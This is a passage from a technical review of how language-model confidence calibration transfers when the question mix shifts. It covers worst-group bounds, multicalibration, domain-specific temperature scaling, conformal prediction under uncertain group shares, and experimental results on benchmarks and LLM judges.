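Wagner tested how well wording alone separates answerable from unanswerable questions. A classifier that used only the words in the question reached an AUROC of 0.87 on SelfAware but 0.59 on CREPE. A classifier trained on the models' internal states reached 0.97 to 0.99 on SelfAware but only 0.69 to 0.73 on CREPE. Much of the apparent success on SelfAware therefore comes from differences in topic and wording. Classifiers trained on internal states from SelfAware still reached 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, so the two sets have something in common.

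Benchmark questions can also be harder than user questions. With plain prompting, Gemini 3 Flash ignored or reinforced the false claim in 69% of the cancer questions with false premises, which a language model had written and doctors had checked, but in only 26% of the Reddit questions. Switching from benchmark to user questions could therefore raise or lower $L$, so an evaluator can't assume that a benchmark value is conservative.

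A random sample of logged questions avoids this problem, because annotators can label which questions are answerable and the evaluator can compare the model's confidences on the two kinds. But if 13% of 1,000 questions are unanswerable and the model gives 5% of those a confidence of 0.9, the evaluator has only six or seven unanswerable questions for estimating $L$ at that level. The evaluator can add unanswerable questions from other logs of similar traffic to estimate $L$, as long as they still estimate $p$ from the random sample alone.

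## When the target mix is uncertain or unknown

An evaluator may know how well calibrated a model is within each question group but not what share of deployment questions each group makes up. A new product, for example, has no log of user questions, and published shares may describe other users or an earlier year. Even without exact shares, the evaluator can bound the calibration error or correct the model's confidences so that the shares matter less.

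### A bound from the worst group

Suppose that within each group, the model gives each confidence level as often on target questions as on source questions, and is right as often at that level. Then the calibration error on the target can't be larger than the error in the worst-calibrated group, whatever share of the target each group makes up.

To prove this, fix the confidence bins in advance. Let $f_g(b)$ be the share of group $g$'s answers in bin $b$, and $d_g(b)$ their average confidence minus their accuracy. The group's calibration error is $E_g=\sum_b f_g(b)\,|d_g(b)|$. If the groups have target shares $q_g$, the target's error is

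$$E_Q=\sum_b\Big|\sum_g q_g f_g(b)\,d_g(b)\Big|\;\le\;\sum_g q_g\sum_b f_g(b)\,|d_g(b)|=\sum_g q_g E_g\;\le\;\max_g E_g.$$

The first inequality holds because the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. The second holds because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. The bins must be fixed because bins chosen to hold equal numbers of answers would move when the mix changed, so the group errors measured on the old bins would no longer apply.

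In the earlier two-group example, the model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, and the group errors are 0.10 for A and 0.20 for B. The error is therefore at most 0.20 for any mix of the two groups.

| Share of A | Actual calibration error | Weighted average of group errors | Worst-group bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 33% (deployment) | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 67% (benchmark) | 0 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
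| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The bound is often loose because it ignores cancellation between groups. It also doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. The sign of the mean gap does show this, and in this example the mean gap lies between −0.10 and +0.20.

Rough knowledge of the shares can tighten the bound considerably. $E_Q$ is a convex function of the shares, so its largest value over a range of shares occurs at a corner of that range, and the evaluator only has to check the corners. In the earlier example with general knowledge, programming and medicine, the group errors are 0.06, 0 and 0.18. With no information about the shares, the bound is 0.18. If medicine makes up at most 30% of the target, the largest possible error is 0.06, which occurs when every question is about general knowledge.

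These bounds apply to the true group errors, which have to be estimated, and the largest of many estimates is usually higher than the largest true error. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and is perfectly calibrated in 20 groups. With 100 graded answers per group, the largest measured error will typically be between 0.08 and 0.09. A small group can also look well calibrated by luck, so a conservative bound uses an upper confidence limit for each group's error.

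### Changes inside a group

The bound fails if the questions within a group change. Suppose half of group B's questions are short and half are long, and the model gets 80% of the short ones and 40% of the long ones right. If deployment contains only the long ones, the error is 0.40, twice the bound.

Real topics can hide differences of this size. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, examined answers by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to computer security questions from MMLU. Among answers with a corrected confidence between 70% and 80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so the topic looked well calibrated. But accuracy was 50.0% when the model had considered several plausible answers in its written reasoning and 90.6% for the other 53 answers, even though average confidence was about 76% in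 both groups.

The published figures imply that about 34 of the 87 answers were of the first kind. If their share rose from 39% to 70%, accuracy would fall to 62% and the model would be overconfident by about 14 percentage points, although every question would still be about computer security. The 50% figure is based on only 34 answers, so its standard error is about 9 points, but the difference between the two kinds is much larger.

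### Multicalibration

Splitting topics further helps only if the evaluator chooses the right split, and a question can belong to several relevant groups at once. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration as a standard of fairness. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap, so the collection can include medical questions, long questions and long medical questions.

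The definition allows a small tolerance $\alpha$. Up to a share $\alpha$ of a group can be set aside. Among the remaining members that receive any given prediction, the average true probability must be within $\alpha$ of that prediction.

They also give a method for correcting the predictions. Applied to a model's confidences, it works as follows:

1. Sort the confidences into narrow intervals.
2. For each group and interval, compare average confidence with accuracy, ignoring combinations with too few answers.
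3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, shift all the confidences in that combination by the difference.
4. Repeat until no combination needs a correction, then replace the confidences in each interval with their average.

In the two-group example, the method moves A's confidence from 0.8 to 0.9 and B's from 0.8 to 0.6. When groups overlap, the method may need several rounds, because correcting the confidences for medical questions also changes those for long medical questions.

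The process always ends. Shifting the confidence of a share $s$ of the answers by their exact average error $d$ lowers the Brier score by $sd^2$. If every correction is at least 0.1 and affects at least 2% of the answers, each one lowers the score by at least 0.0002. If every answer starts with a confidence of 1/2, the Brier score starts at 0.25, and it can't fall below zero, so there can be at most 1,250 corrections.

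Overfitting is a risk because each correction changes which answers share a confidence level, so later checks depend on earlier results. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues add noise to the checks to limit this. The number of graded answers their guarantee requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but halving $\alpha$ for greater precision multiplies it by about 45.

### Covering many targets at once

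Multicalibration also protects against many changes in the mix of questions, even when the evaluator doesn't know which change will occur. Under covariate shift, the mean gap on a target with importance weights $w$ is $E_P[w\,(C-Y)]$, where $P$ is the source. If this expectation is at most $\alpha$ in absolute value for every weight function in some class, then so is the mean gap on every target whose weights belong to that class.

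The evaluator also doesn't have to check each weight function separately. Suppose 25% of benchmark questions are medical and 40% are long, and a target has the weights

$$w(x)=0.6+0.8\,m(x)+0.5\,l(x),$$

where $m$ is 1 for medical questions, $l$ is 1 for long ones, and both are 0 otherwise. A question that is both counts 1.9 times, and one that is neither counts 0.6 times. The weighted residual is the same combination of three simpler residuals, $E_P[C-Y]$, $E_P[m(C-Y)]$ and $E_P[l(C-Y)]$. If each is at most 0.01 in absolute value, the target's mean gap is at most (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.5) × 0.01 = 0.019. The same three checks cover every other combination of these functions, although larger coefficients give a weaker bound.

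In *Universal adaptability*, Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) use this idea to estimate averages in new populations. They fit a prediction function once to labelled source data, then average its predictions over unlabelled cases from any target. They call the function universally adaptable if, for every target, its estimate has at most slightly more error than one that uses weights fitted to that target. An evaluator could similarly fit a correction to a language model's confidences once, then estimate the model's accuracy on a new service by averaging the corrected confidences over that service's ungraded questions. PAPE, by contrast, needs a new weighted map for each target.

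If the true weights aren't in the class, the bound grows by at most the average distance between them and the nearest weights in the class. Kim and colleagues also assume covariate shift, as importance weighting does.

Kim and colleagues use a weaker form of multicalibration, often called multiaccuracy. It controls the mean gap but not the reliability curve. Controlling calibration error requires the weighted residual to be small within each confidence bin. If the residual for each of the three functions were at most 0.002 in each of ten bins, the binned calibration error for the target in the example would be at most 0.038.

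Calibration within groups on the target requires an even richer class of functions. Under the condition in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024), the class must contain the product of each group's function and the target's weights. For example, to keep medical questions calibrated when long questions become more common, the class must include a function for long medical questions. *HappyMap* (2023) extends the approach from estimating averages to prediction and uncertainty estimates for unknown targets. According to *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), multicalibrated predictors in earlier work performed about as well as target-specific weighting, and often better.

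### Groups from topics and reasoning traces

Fedorova and colleagues tested how well multicalibrated confidences carry over between benchmarks. They asked Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions from MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, and short-answer questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. Their starting confidence was P(True), computed as the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

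They built topic groups by clustering question embeddings, which gave 27 to 42 groups per benchmark. These groups overlap, and 37.7% of the MMLU questions belong to more than one. For the other groups, a second model, Gemma4-31B, read only the reasoning trace (the text Qwen3 wrote before its answer) and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it. These included whether the trace expresses uncertainty, treats at least two answers as plausible, retracts an earlier claim, or checks a step independently.

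The researchers then repeatedly corrected whichever combination of group and confidence would lower the Brier score most. On new questions from the same benchmark, using both kinds of group lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with using topics alone. Simple features such as trace length and the frequency of words like "perhaps" provided part of this gain without a second model. On MMLU-Pro, the score was 0.163 with topics alone, 0.148 with these features added, and 0.139 with Gemma's labels added instead.

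Adding more groups doesn't always help, because an early correction can give two kinds of question the same confidence, and later corrections may then be unable to separate them. Fedorova and colleagues construct an example in which adding a group makes the final Brier score worse for this reason.

For the transfers, they fitted the corrections on one benchmark and applied them unchanged to another. The table gives the Brier scores for all twelve combinations.

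| Fitted on → tested on | Original confidence | Topics | Reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro → MMLU | 0.233 | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.119 |
| TriviaQA → MMLU | 0.233 | 0.185 | 0.128 | 0.130 |
| PopQA → MMLU | 0.233 | 0.432 | 0.240 | 0.269 |
| MMLU → MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.171 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| TriviaQA → MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.246 | 0.164 | 0.168 |
| PopQA → MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.459 | 0.323 | 0.337 |
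| MMLU → TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.272 | 0.184 | 0.190 |
| MMLU-Pro → TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.245 | 0.174 | 0.176 |
| PopQA → TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.271 | 0.208 | 0.212 |
| MMLU → PopQA | 0.382 | 0.468 | 0.245 | 0.259 |
| MMLU-Pro → PopQA | 0.382 | 0.366 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| TriviaQA → PopQA | 0.382 | 0.220 | 0.159 | 0.169 |

Corrections based on topics alone made the original confidences worse in three cases. Adding reasoning groups to topics improved all twelve transfers, and reasoning groups alone did better than the combination in eleven of them. Fedorova and colleagues suggest that topics from one benchmark may represent another benchmark's questions poorly, whereas an expression of doubt means much the same in both.

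Transfers involving PopQA worked much less well. Qwen3 answered only 21% of PopQA questions correctly, compared with 83% for MMLU. Corrections transferred from PopQA to MMLU using both kinds of group had a Brier score of 0.269, about twice the 0.139 that would result from giving every MMLU answer a confidence of 83%. In five of the twelve transfers, all involving PopQA, corrections using both kinds of group scored worse than reporting the target's overall accuracy for every answer. An evaluator wouldn't know that accuracy in advance but could estimate it from a small graded sample.

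These failures are consistent with the theory, which requires questions in the same groups and with the same original confidence to have the same chance of being answered correctly, a condition that evidently didn't hold here. Corrections fitted on the tested benchmark itself, again with both kinds of group, scored 0.112 on MMLU and 0.109 on PopQA.

### A temperature for each domain

Fedorova and colleagues fitted each set of corrections to a single benchmark. With labelled data from several sources, called domains, a method can also learn how the best correction varies between them. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, do this for image classifiers:

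1. Fit a separate temperature to the labelled examples from each domain.
2. Represent each example by the classifier's internal features and pair it with its domain's temperature.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the temperature from the features.
4. For a new example, predict a temperature and use it to correct the confidence.

The last step doesn't require knowing the new example's domain. Two examples with the same original confidence can therefore receive different corrections, which is impossible with a single temperature.

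They tested the method on photographs with various kinds of digital damage (ImageNet-C), microscope images of cells from different experiments (RxRx1), and landmark photographs grouped by contributor (GLDv2). The table gives the average ECE, in percent, of a ResNet-50 classifier on domains not used to fit the correction.

| Dataset | No correction | One temperature | Multi-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
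| ImageNet-C | 6.87 | 5.70 | 4.55 |
| RxRx1 | 26.22 | 13.78 | 5.25 |
| GLDv2 | 11.36 | 10.75 | 9.76 |

The gain was large for cell images but modest for landmarks. On each dataset, the method did better than a single temperature in more than half of the unseen domains and slightly worse in the rest. It helped most where a single temperature left a large error.

Yu, Bates and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in a new domain. The main part is the average error on the known domains, weighted to resemble the new one as closely as possible, plus a term for the difference that remains. Other terms cover limited data and the possibility that no single correction works well on both the known domains and the new one. As with the worst-group bound, a new mixture of familiar domains is much easier to handle than an unfamiliar domain. For a language model, the domains could be benchmarks or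 existing products, but a handful of benchmarks might not be enough to learn how temperature varies with the question.

### Uncertain shares in prediction sets

When an evaluator has only a small sample of the target, the estimated group shares are uncertain. *CS-WCP* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) builds conformal prediction sets that account for this uncertainty, for models that judge other models' answers. Each set contains "the judge is correct", "the judge is wrong" or both.

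The method first computes a confidence interval for every group's share in the source and in the target. Suppose a group makes up 24 of 120 source questions and 72 of 120 target questions. The usual 95% intervals are about 13% to 28% and 51% to 69%, so its importance weight could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 5.2, with a point estimate of 3. The method uses somewhat wider intervals so that all of them are likely to contain the true shares at once. It then adds a verdict to the set if any combination of weights within the intervals would include it. This is quick to check because the most favourable combination puts each group's weight at its upper or lower limit.

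Shihab and Afrin prove that the share of sets containing the correct verdict is at least

$$1-\alpha-\delta_w-\tau_A-\kappa.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the intended error rate and $\delta_w$ is the chance that an interval misses the true share. The penalty $\tau_A$ accounts for changes within groups, and the penalty $\kappa$ accounts for changes in the chance of each verdict for the same input. The evaluator can use ungraded questions to control $\delta_w$, but not to bound $\kappa$.

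The researchers first created 336 shifts by changing the proportions of known kinds of answer, such as answers from three different models. They then tested 336 natural shifts from one task to another, using three groups found by clustering the text. They aimed for 90% coverage and counted a shift as a failure if its measured coverage was lower.

| Method | Created shifts: coverage | Failures | Average set size | Natural shifts: coverage | Failures | Average set size |
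|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 95.4% | 44 | 1.65 | 88.2% | 128 | 1.61 |
| Estimated group weights | 96.4% | 28 | 1.70 | 95.1% | 59 | 1.84 |
| CS-WCP | 97.3% | 13 | 1.74 | 96.2% | 48 | 1.87 |

CS-WCP had the fewest failures of these three methods, but much of the improvement came from returning larger sets. On the created shifts, aiming for 92.5% coverage without weights gave 16 failures and the same average set size as CS-WCP. On the natural shifts, using estimated group weights and aiming for 92.5% coverage gave 38 failures, fewer than CS-WCP, with sets averaging 1.89 verdicts.

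A set with both verdicts always includes the correct one but gives the user no information. Returning both verdicts for a random 93.5% of cases and an empty set for the rest would give 93.5% coverage with an average set size of 1.87. On the natural shifts, CS-WCP's sets have the same average size and 96.2% coverage.

Good coverage doesn't imply good calibration, and Shihab and Afrin state that their method doesn't certify a Brier score or an ECE. An evaluator can still take their intervals for the target shares and compute the largest calibration error that shares within those intervals allow.

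The groups may also fail to capture a change unrelated to the questions. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the models and the mix of questions the same but varied the sampling temperature and the quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits. On MMLU-Pro, calibrating under the deployment settings gave prediction sets for eight small models an average coverage of 90.2%. Calibrating under other settings gave an average coverage of 63.9%, and the lowest coverage was 50.8%.

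If the deployment settings are known, the evaluator should use them when measuring calibration. Otherwise, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating separately under each possible setting and using the largest threshold. This guarantees the intended coverage under all the settings, but makes the prediction sets larger than necessary for most of them.

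## How well calibration carries over in experiments

Every correction for a new mix of questions assumes that something stays the same between source and target, which can't be confirmed from ungraded questions. Researchers can test this assumption by fitting a correction on one set of questions, applying it unchanged to another, and grading the answers there. Afrin and Shihab ran 1,176 of these transfers with models that judge other models' answers. Other groups have transferred corrections between mathematics benchmarks or between sets of factual questions, or have trained a model to state its confidence on one subject and tested it on others.

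### Judges on eight tasks

The eight tasks are school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU), reading comprehension, two kinds of yes-or-no question, summaries of conversations, programming, and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered 40 questions from each. A judge model, given the question and a reference answer, then scored how correct each answer was on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers treated this score as the judge's confidence.

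Afrin and Shihab split each task's questions into a set of 24 and a set of 16. They fitted recalibration maps to the 24 graded answers from the source task and tested the maps on the 24 answers from the target task. They kept the target's other 16 questions for methods that use information from the target. They ran 448 transfers, one for each combination of eight judges with 1 to 7 billion parameters and 56 ordered pairs of tasks, and repeated them all with answers from a second small model, Llama-3.2-1B. They also ran 224 transfers with four judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 56 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

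The table gives average results for the first 448 transfers. A transfer counts as worse if the correction raised the Brier score on the target.

| Correction | Brier score | ECE | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | 0.393 | – |
| Platt scaling, fitted on the source | 0.362 | 0.371 | 34% |
| The same, with importance weights | 0.362 | 0.371 | 34% |
| The same, with a label-shift correction (EM) | 0.437 | 0.439 | 49% |
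| Temperature, fitted on the source | 0.267 | 0.281 | 13% |
| Temperature, fitted on the seven other tasks | 0.251 | 0.271 | 17% |
| Platt scaling, fitted on 16 target answers | 0.278 | 0.257 | 12% |
| Temperature, fitted on 16 target answers | 0.243 | 0.254 | 9% |

A temperature fitted on the 16 target answers did slightly better than one fitted on ten times as many answers from other tasks. The two methods' uncertainty intervals overlap heavily, but the target temperature came first or tied for first in all ten random splits of the questions.

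None of these results is good in absolute terms. Reporting 0.5 for every answer gives a Brier score of 0.25, and the best method barely beats that. The judges' scores were also poor at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.61. Much of the gain from temperature scaling may therefore come from pushing extreme scores towards 0.5.

Platt scaling probably transferred worse because it also adds a constant, which is fitted to the source's accuracy and then applied to the target. In a fifth of the source fits, the map gave nearly every answer the same confidence. If 90% of the source answers are correct, that confidence is 0.9, and on a target where only 30% are correct, the Brier score is 0.57.

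Platt scaling fitted on the source hurt better judges more. For the four larger judges, it raised the Brier score by an average of 0.018 from a starting score of 0.299, and it made 55% of transfers worse. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the score from 0.232 to 0.284. Platt scaling fitted on 16 target answers lowered the score by 0.118 for the larger judges and by 0.052 for Sonnet, and it made no Sonnet transfer worse. Sonnet is the only frontier model in the study, so its results are weak evidence about other frontier models.

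### Artificial shifts and real ones

Importance weighting made no difference in the transfers between tasks. To find out why, Afrin and Shihab created known kinds of shift from the judges' scores, each with 200 source answers and 2,000 target answers. The table gives average Brier scores on the target answers.

| Shift | Platt scaling | With estimated correction | With the true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
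| Strong covariate shift | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mild covariate shift | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Label shift | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Conditional shift | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Real change of task | 0.362 | 0.362 | – |

For the strong covariate shift, the researchers made 75% of the answers with low scores correct but only 25% of those with high scores. The source contained mostly high scores and the target mostly low ones. Their version of Platt scaling can't fit a curve that falls as scores rise, so without weights its predictions stayed close to the source's accuracy. Weighting moved them towards the target's accuracy, and estimated weights worked as well as true ones. Under the mild shift, an ordinary Platt map fitted the curve well enough that the mix of scores hardly mattered. For the conditional shift, the researchers reversed the relationship between score and correctness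 in the target only, and weighting couldn't help. All three results agree with the theory.

The real transfers failed for lack of overlap. The classifier that estimated the weights used words and pairs of words as features, and it typically separated the two tasks perfectly. A programming exercise and a question about a summary share little vocabulary. With only 24 source and 16 target texts, the classifier could also have memorised them. After clipping and normalisation, the weights of the source questions were nearly equal.

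The median effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24, mentioned earlier, means only that the weights typically differed from their average by about 6%, too little to change the fitted map noticeably. It is therefore not evidence of good overlap. The study doesn't rule out that topics or embeddings would have given more overlap than word counts.

The label-shift correction helped when the shift was label shift, but it achieved only about a third of the improvement possible with the true outcome frequencies. On real changes of task, it was the only method that made the average Brier score worse than no correction. It did more harm with the second answering model, raising the score by 0.043 and making 59% of transfers worse. A new task changes which mistakes a model makes and how a judge scores them, so the label-shift assumption is unlikely to hold. The correction also estimated the new accuracy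 from only 16 target scores, so some of the harm may be due to noise.

### Accuracy gaps as a warning

A large difference in accuracy between source and target is some reason to expect a map to fail. If average corrected confidence equals accuracy on the source, the map's calibration error on the target is at least the change in accuracy minus the change in average corrected confidence. For example, if accuracy falls from 80% to 60% while average corrected confidence falls only from 80% to 75%, the calibration error is at least 0.15. If confidence also falls to 60%, this lower bound is zero, but errors at individual confidence levels may still be large.

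The accuracy gap only weakly predicted the change in Brier score after a Platt transfer. The correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and for the second answering model it was 0.09. The correlation would have been 0.44 if the gap had been computed with the same labels used to test the map, so reusing labels can make the gap look much more useful than it is. For both answering models, the judge's uncorrected Brier score on 16 target answers was a better predictor of how well a transferred map would do.

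Afrin and Shihab also turned the lower bound into a test that rejects a map only if its calibration error is almost certainly above a chosen limit. The test must allow for sampling error in several averages, and with 16 labels from each side, this allowance is so large that the test never rejected a map in the real data. With 1,024 labels from each side and six candidate maps, the allowance is still 0.33. In simulations of that size, the test detected 13% of the maps whose calibration error exceeded 0.10.

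The study supports conclusions about averages but not about particular pairs of tasks. With 24 test answers, the standard error of the accuracy is about 10 percentage points when half are correct. The first 448 transfers reuse the same eight judges and eight tasks, so they provide much less information than 448 independent tests. The answers come from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and nearly all the judges are small by current standards. The judges were also given a reference answer, so their task was quite different from judging their own answers to a user. Some of the grading is doubtful because a small model graded the 65% of summaries whose overlap with the reference was borderline.

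### Easy and hard mathematics

In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) transferred calibration maps between GSM8K and GSMHard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, for two open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 82% of GSM8K questions correctly but 35% of GSMHard questions, and Qwen3-4B answered 94% and 70%. The models' confidence, measured as the average probability of the tokens in the final answer, was close to 1 on both sets.

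The researchers compared temperature scaling with isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never falls. The table gives the ECE on the target.

| Model, source → target | No correction | Transferred temperature | Transferred isotonic map | Isotonic map fitted on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K → GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.539 | 0.413 | 0.064 |
| Llama, GSMHard → GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.056 |
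| Qwen, GSM8K → GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.244 | 0.264 | 0.077 |
| Qwen, GSMHard → GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.051 | 0.304 | 0.019 |

Moving a calibration map from the easy set (GSM8K) to the hard one (GSMHard) always helped, while the reverse usually did harm. This is probably because raw confidence barely differs between the sets, so the map mostly reflects accuracy on the source set. A map from GSM8K lowers Llama's confidence a little, which reduces the error on GSMHard but still leaves it very large, while a map from GSMHard lowers confidence far too much for GSM8K. The helpful direction would presumably be different for a model that was underconfident on the easy set.

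Moving a map between models was even riskier. The temperature fitted to Qwen on GSM8K raised Llama's ECE on the same questions from 0.166 to 0.824. Llama's accuracy was also 0.824, so the temperature must have pushed Llama's confidence to almost zero. A high temperature can do this because Ma and colleagues apply it to the scores of all possible tokens, which spreads the probability over the whole vocabulary. Llama's temperature, however, left Qwen's ECE on GSM8K almost unchanged.

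*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on a mixture of multiple-choice benchmarks, and the effect of a single transferred temperature also differed between these models. A temperature fitted outside that domain raised the ECE from 0.178 to 0.251 for a Llama model and from 0.058 to 0.095 for Vicuna. It lowered the ECE from 0.112 to 0.061 for OLMo and from 0.335 to 0.274 for Mistral. With a temperature fitted on the target domain, all four models had an ECE below 0.06.

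### Calibration and ranking on factual questions

A recalibration map that always rises with confidence ranks answers in the same order as before. It can therefore fix calibration, but it doesn't change AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A more flexible map can change the ranking, which may raise or lower AUROC.

In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fitted small neural networks that turn an uncertainty score into a probability of being correct. They applied networks fitted on one dataset to another, using TriviaQA (general knowledge), SciQ (science) and PopQA (facts about people and things, often obscure ones). The table gives ECE and AUROC in percent for Ministral-3-8B, averaged over ten uncertainty scores, including token probabilities, stated confidence and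 agreement between repeated answers.

| Map fitted on | TriviaQA: ECE / AUROC | SciQ: ECE / AUROC | PopQA: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 27.1 / 70.2 | 33.1 / 64.4 | 35.3 / 77.2 |
| TriviaQA | 9.6 / 73.4 | 13.3 / 69.4 | 26.0 / 77.4 |
| SciQ | 12.6 / 71.4 | 6.5 / 69.9 | 16.7 / 71.1 |
| PopQA | 20.6 / 70.4 | 18.8 / 64.1 | 13.8 / 79.8 |

Every transferred map lowered the average ECE, but part of this improvement is only a change of scale, since several of the ten scores were never meant as probabilities of being correct. Maps transferred between TriviaQA and SciQ performed fairly close to maps fitted on the target itself. PopQA was the difficult dataset, both as source and as target, and Fedorova and colleagues also found it difficult for their multicalibrated predictors. The map from SciQ to PopQA halved the ECE but lowered AUROC by six points, so the confidences were better calibrated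 on average but worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

A better Brier score doesn't guarantee that a confidence threshold will work on the target questions. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B answer factual questions and then assess each answer with P(True). They fitted Platt scaling to 500 graded TriviaQA answers and applied it unchanged to NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches. The scaling lowered the Brier score on NQ-Open from 0.544 to 0.237 but left AUROC at 0.648.

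The system showed an answer only if its corrected confidence was above 65%. If the confidences were calibrated, fewer than 35% of the answers shown should be wrong. On TriviaQA, 23% were wrong. On NQ-Open, the system showed 106 answers and 63% were wrong. The map had removed a lot of overconfidence, but the corrected confidences were still too high on NQ-Open.

Terven and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of the model to predict whether answers were correct. On NQ-Open it had a better AUROC (0.787) and Brier score (0.172) than P(True), but 46% of the answers it showed at the same threshold were wrong. The true error rates are probably lower, because they required an exact match with a reference answer. They reviewed 75 NQ-Open responses and found 19 correct answers that the matching program had marked wrong. Under a scoring rule that penalises mistakes, the better selector still scored slightly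 below a system that never answers, even after they corrected the reviewed labels.

### Confidence learned in training

A recalibration map takes only the raw confidence as input, so it must treat two answers with the same raw confidence alike. Training can instead teach a model to use the question and its own reasoning when it states a confidence. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to do this on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

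The model states one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. During training, it attempts each problem several times. Training penalizes the first confidence by its squared difference from the share of attempts that succeed, and the second by its squared difference from 1 if the answer is correct or 0 if it is wrong. Under both penalties, the best strategy is to state the true probability. A separate reward for correct answers keeps the model from learning to give wrong answers with low confidence.

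Finlay and colleagues then tested the second confidence on other subjects without further training. They used GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Both models answered only about 5% of the SimpleQA questions correctly.

| Test questions | 7B: ECE before → after | 7B: AUROC after | 30B: ECE before → after | 30B: AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
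| Mathematics | 0.208 → 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.137 → 0.022 | 0.797 |
| GPQA | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.585 | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.809 | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.669 | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.673 |

The 30B model's calibration carried over almost completely to GPQA. Its ECE was about five times as high on TriviaQA as on mathematics, even though it ranked answers better on TriviaQA. On SimpleQA, the larger model got 5% of answers correct and had an ECE of 0.399, so its average confidence would be about 45% if it was overconfident throughout. Its Brier score was 0.214, whereas reporting 5% confidence for every answer would score under 0.05.

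A good result on the source can be misleading, as the comparison method CoCA-lite shows. CoCA-lite elicits confidence only before the model reasons. On mathematics, its ECE for the 30B model was 0.023, almost as low as CALIBER's, but its AUROC was 0.508. Its ECE was 0.190 on GPQA, 0.183 on TriviaQA and 0.756 on SimpleQA. A constant confidence of about 80% would produce all four ECE values, and the published Brier scores are consistent with this explanation. CoCA-lite looked calibrated on mathematics because the model's accuracy there happened to be 83%.

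Two methods that rank answers well and are equally calibrated on the source can still transfer differently. When the researchers swapped the training targets of the two confidences, the 7B model's ECE on mathematics was 0.024, slightly better than CALIBER's 0.028. But its ECE on SimpleQA was 0.529 instead of 0.296, and it was also worse on GPQA and TriviaQA. Anyone choosing between the two versions by their mathematics results would have picked the one that transferred worse. All the mathematics results may also be slightly too good, because the researchers used the same questions to choose which stage of training to use.

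Calibration training can also worsen calibration on new questions. Jin and colleagues trained four models on PopQA and tested them on TriviaQA, measuring confidence by how often repeated answers had the same meaning. The average ECE was 0.085 without calibration training. Their method, CALM, which encourages less concentrated predictions while preserving performance on the training task, lowered it to 0.067. A simpler penalty on concentrated predictions raised it to 0.102, and a competing calibration method raised it to 0.111 even after tuning. Label smoothing, which trains a model towards slightly uncertain labels, raised it to 0.646.

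These studies don't show whether learned confidence generally transfers better than a map, since Finlay and colleagues didn't test maps on the same models. Training uses more information than fitting a map, but it takes far more compute and can change the model's answers. Training Mistral with CALM on a different kind of data lowered its accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 60% to 52%.

### What a small labelled sample buys

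The impossibility argument for ungraded questions no longer applies once an evaluator has some graded target answers. How much the evaluator can learn from these answers depends on what they want to estimate. If the true accuracy in a confidence bin is 80%, the accuracy measured from $n$ labels in that bin has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/n}$.

| Labels | All in one bin | Spread equally over ten bins |
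|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 points | 32 points |
| 100 | 4 points | 13 points |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 4 points |

Sixteen labels in one bin are enough to detect that answers given at 90% confidence are right only 55% of the time, a difference of nearly three standard errors. They are too few to reliably distinguish 90% accuracy from 80%. Spread over ten bins, they average fewer than two per bin, which is too few for a usable reliability curve.

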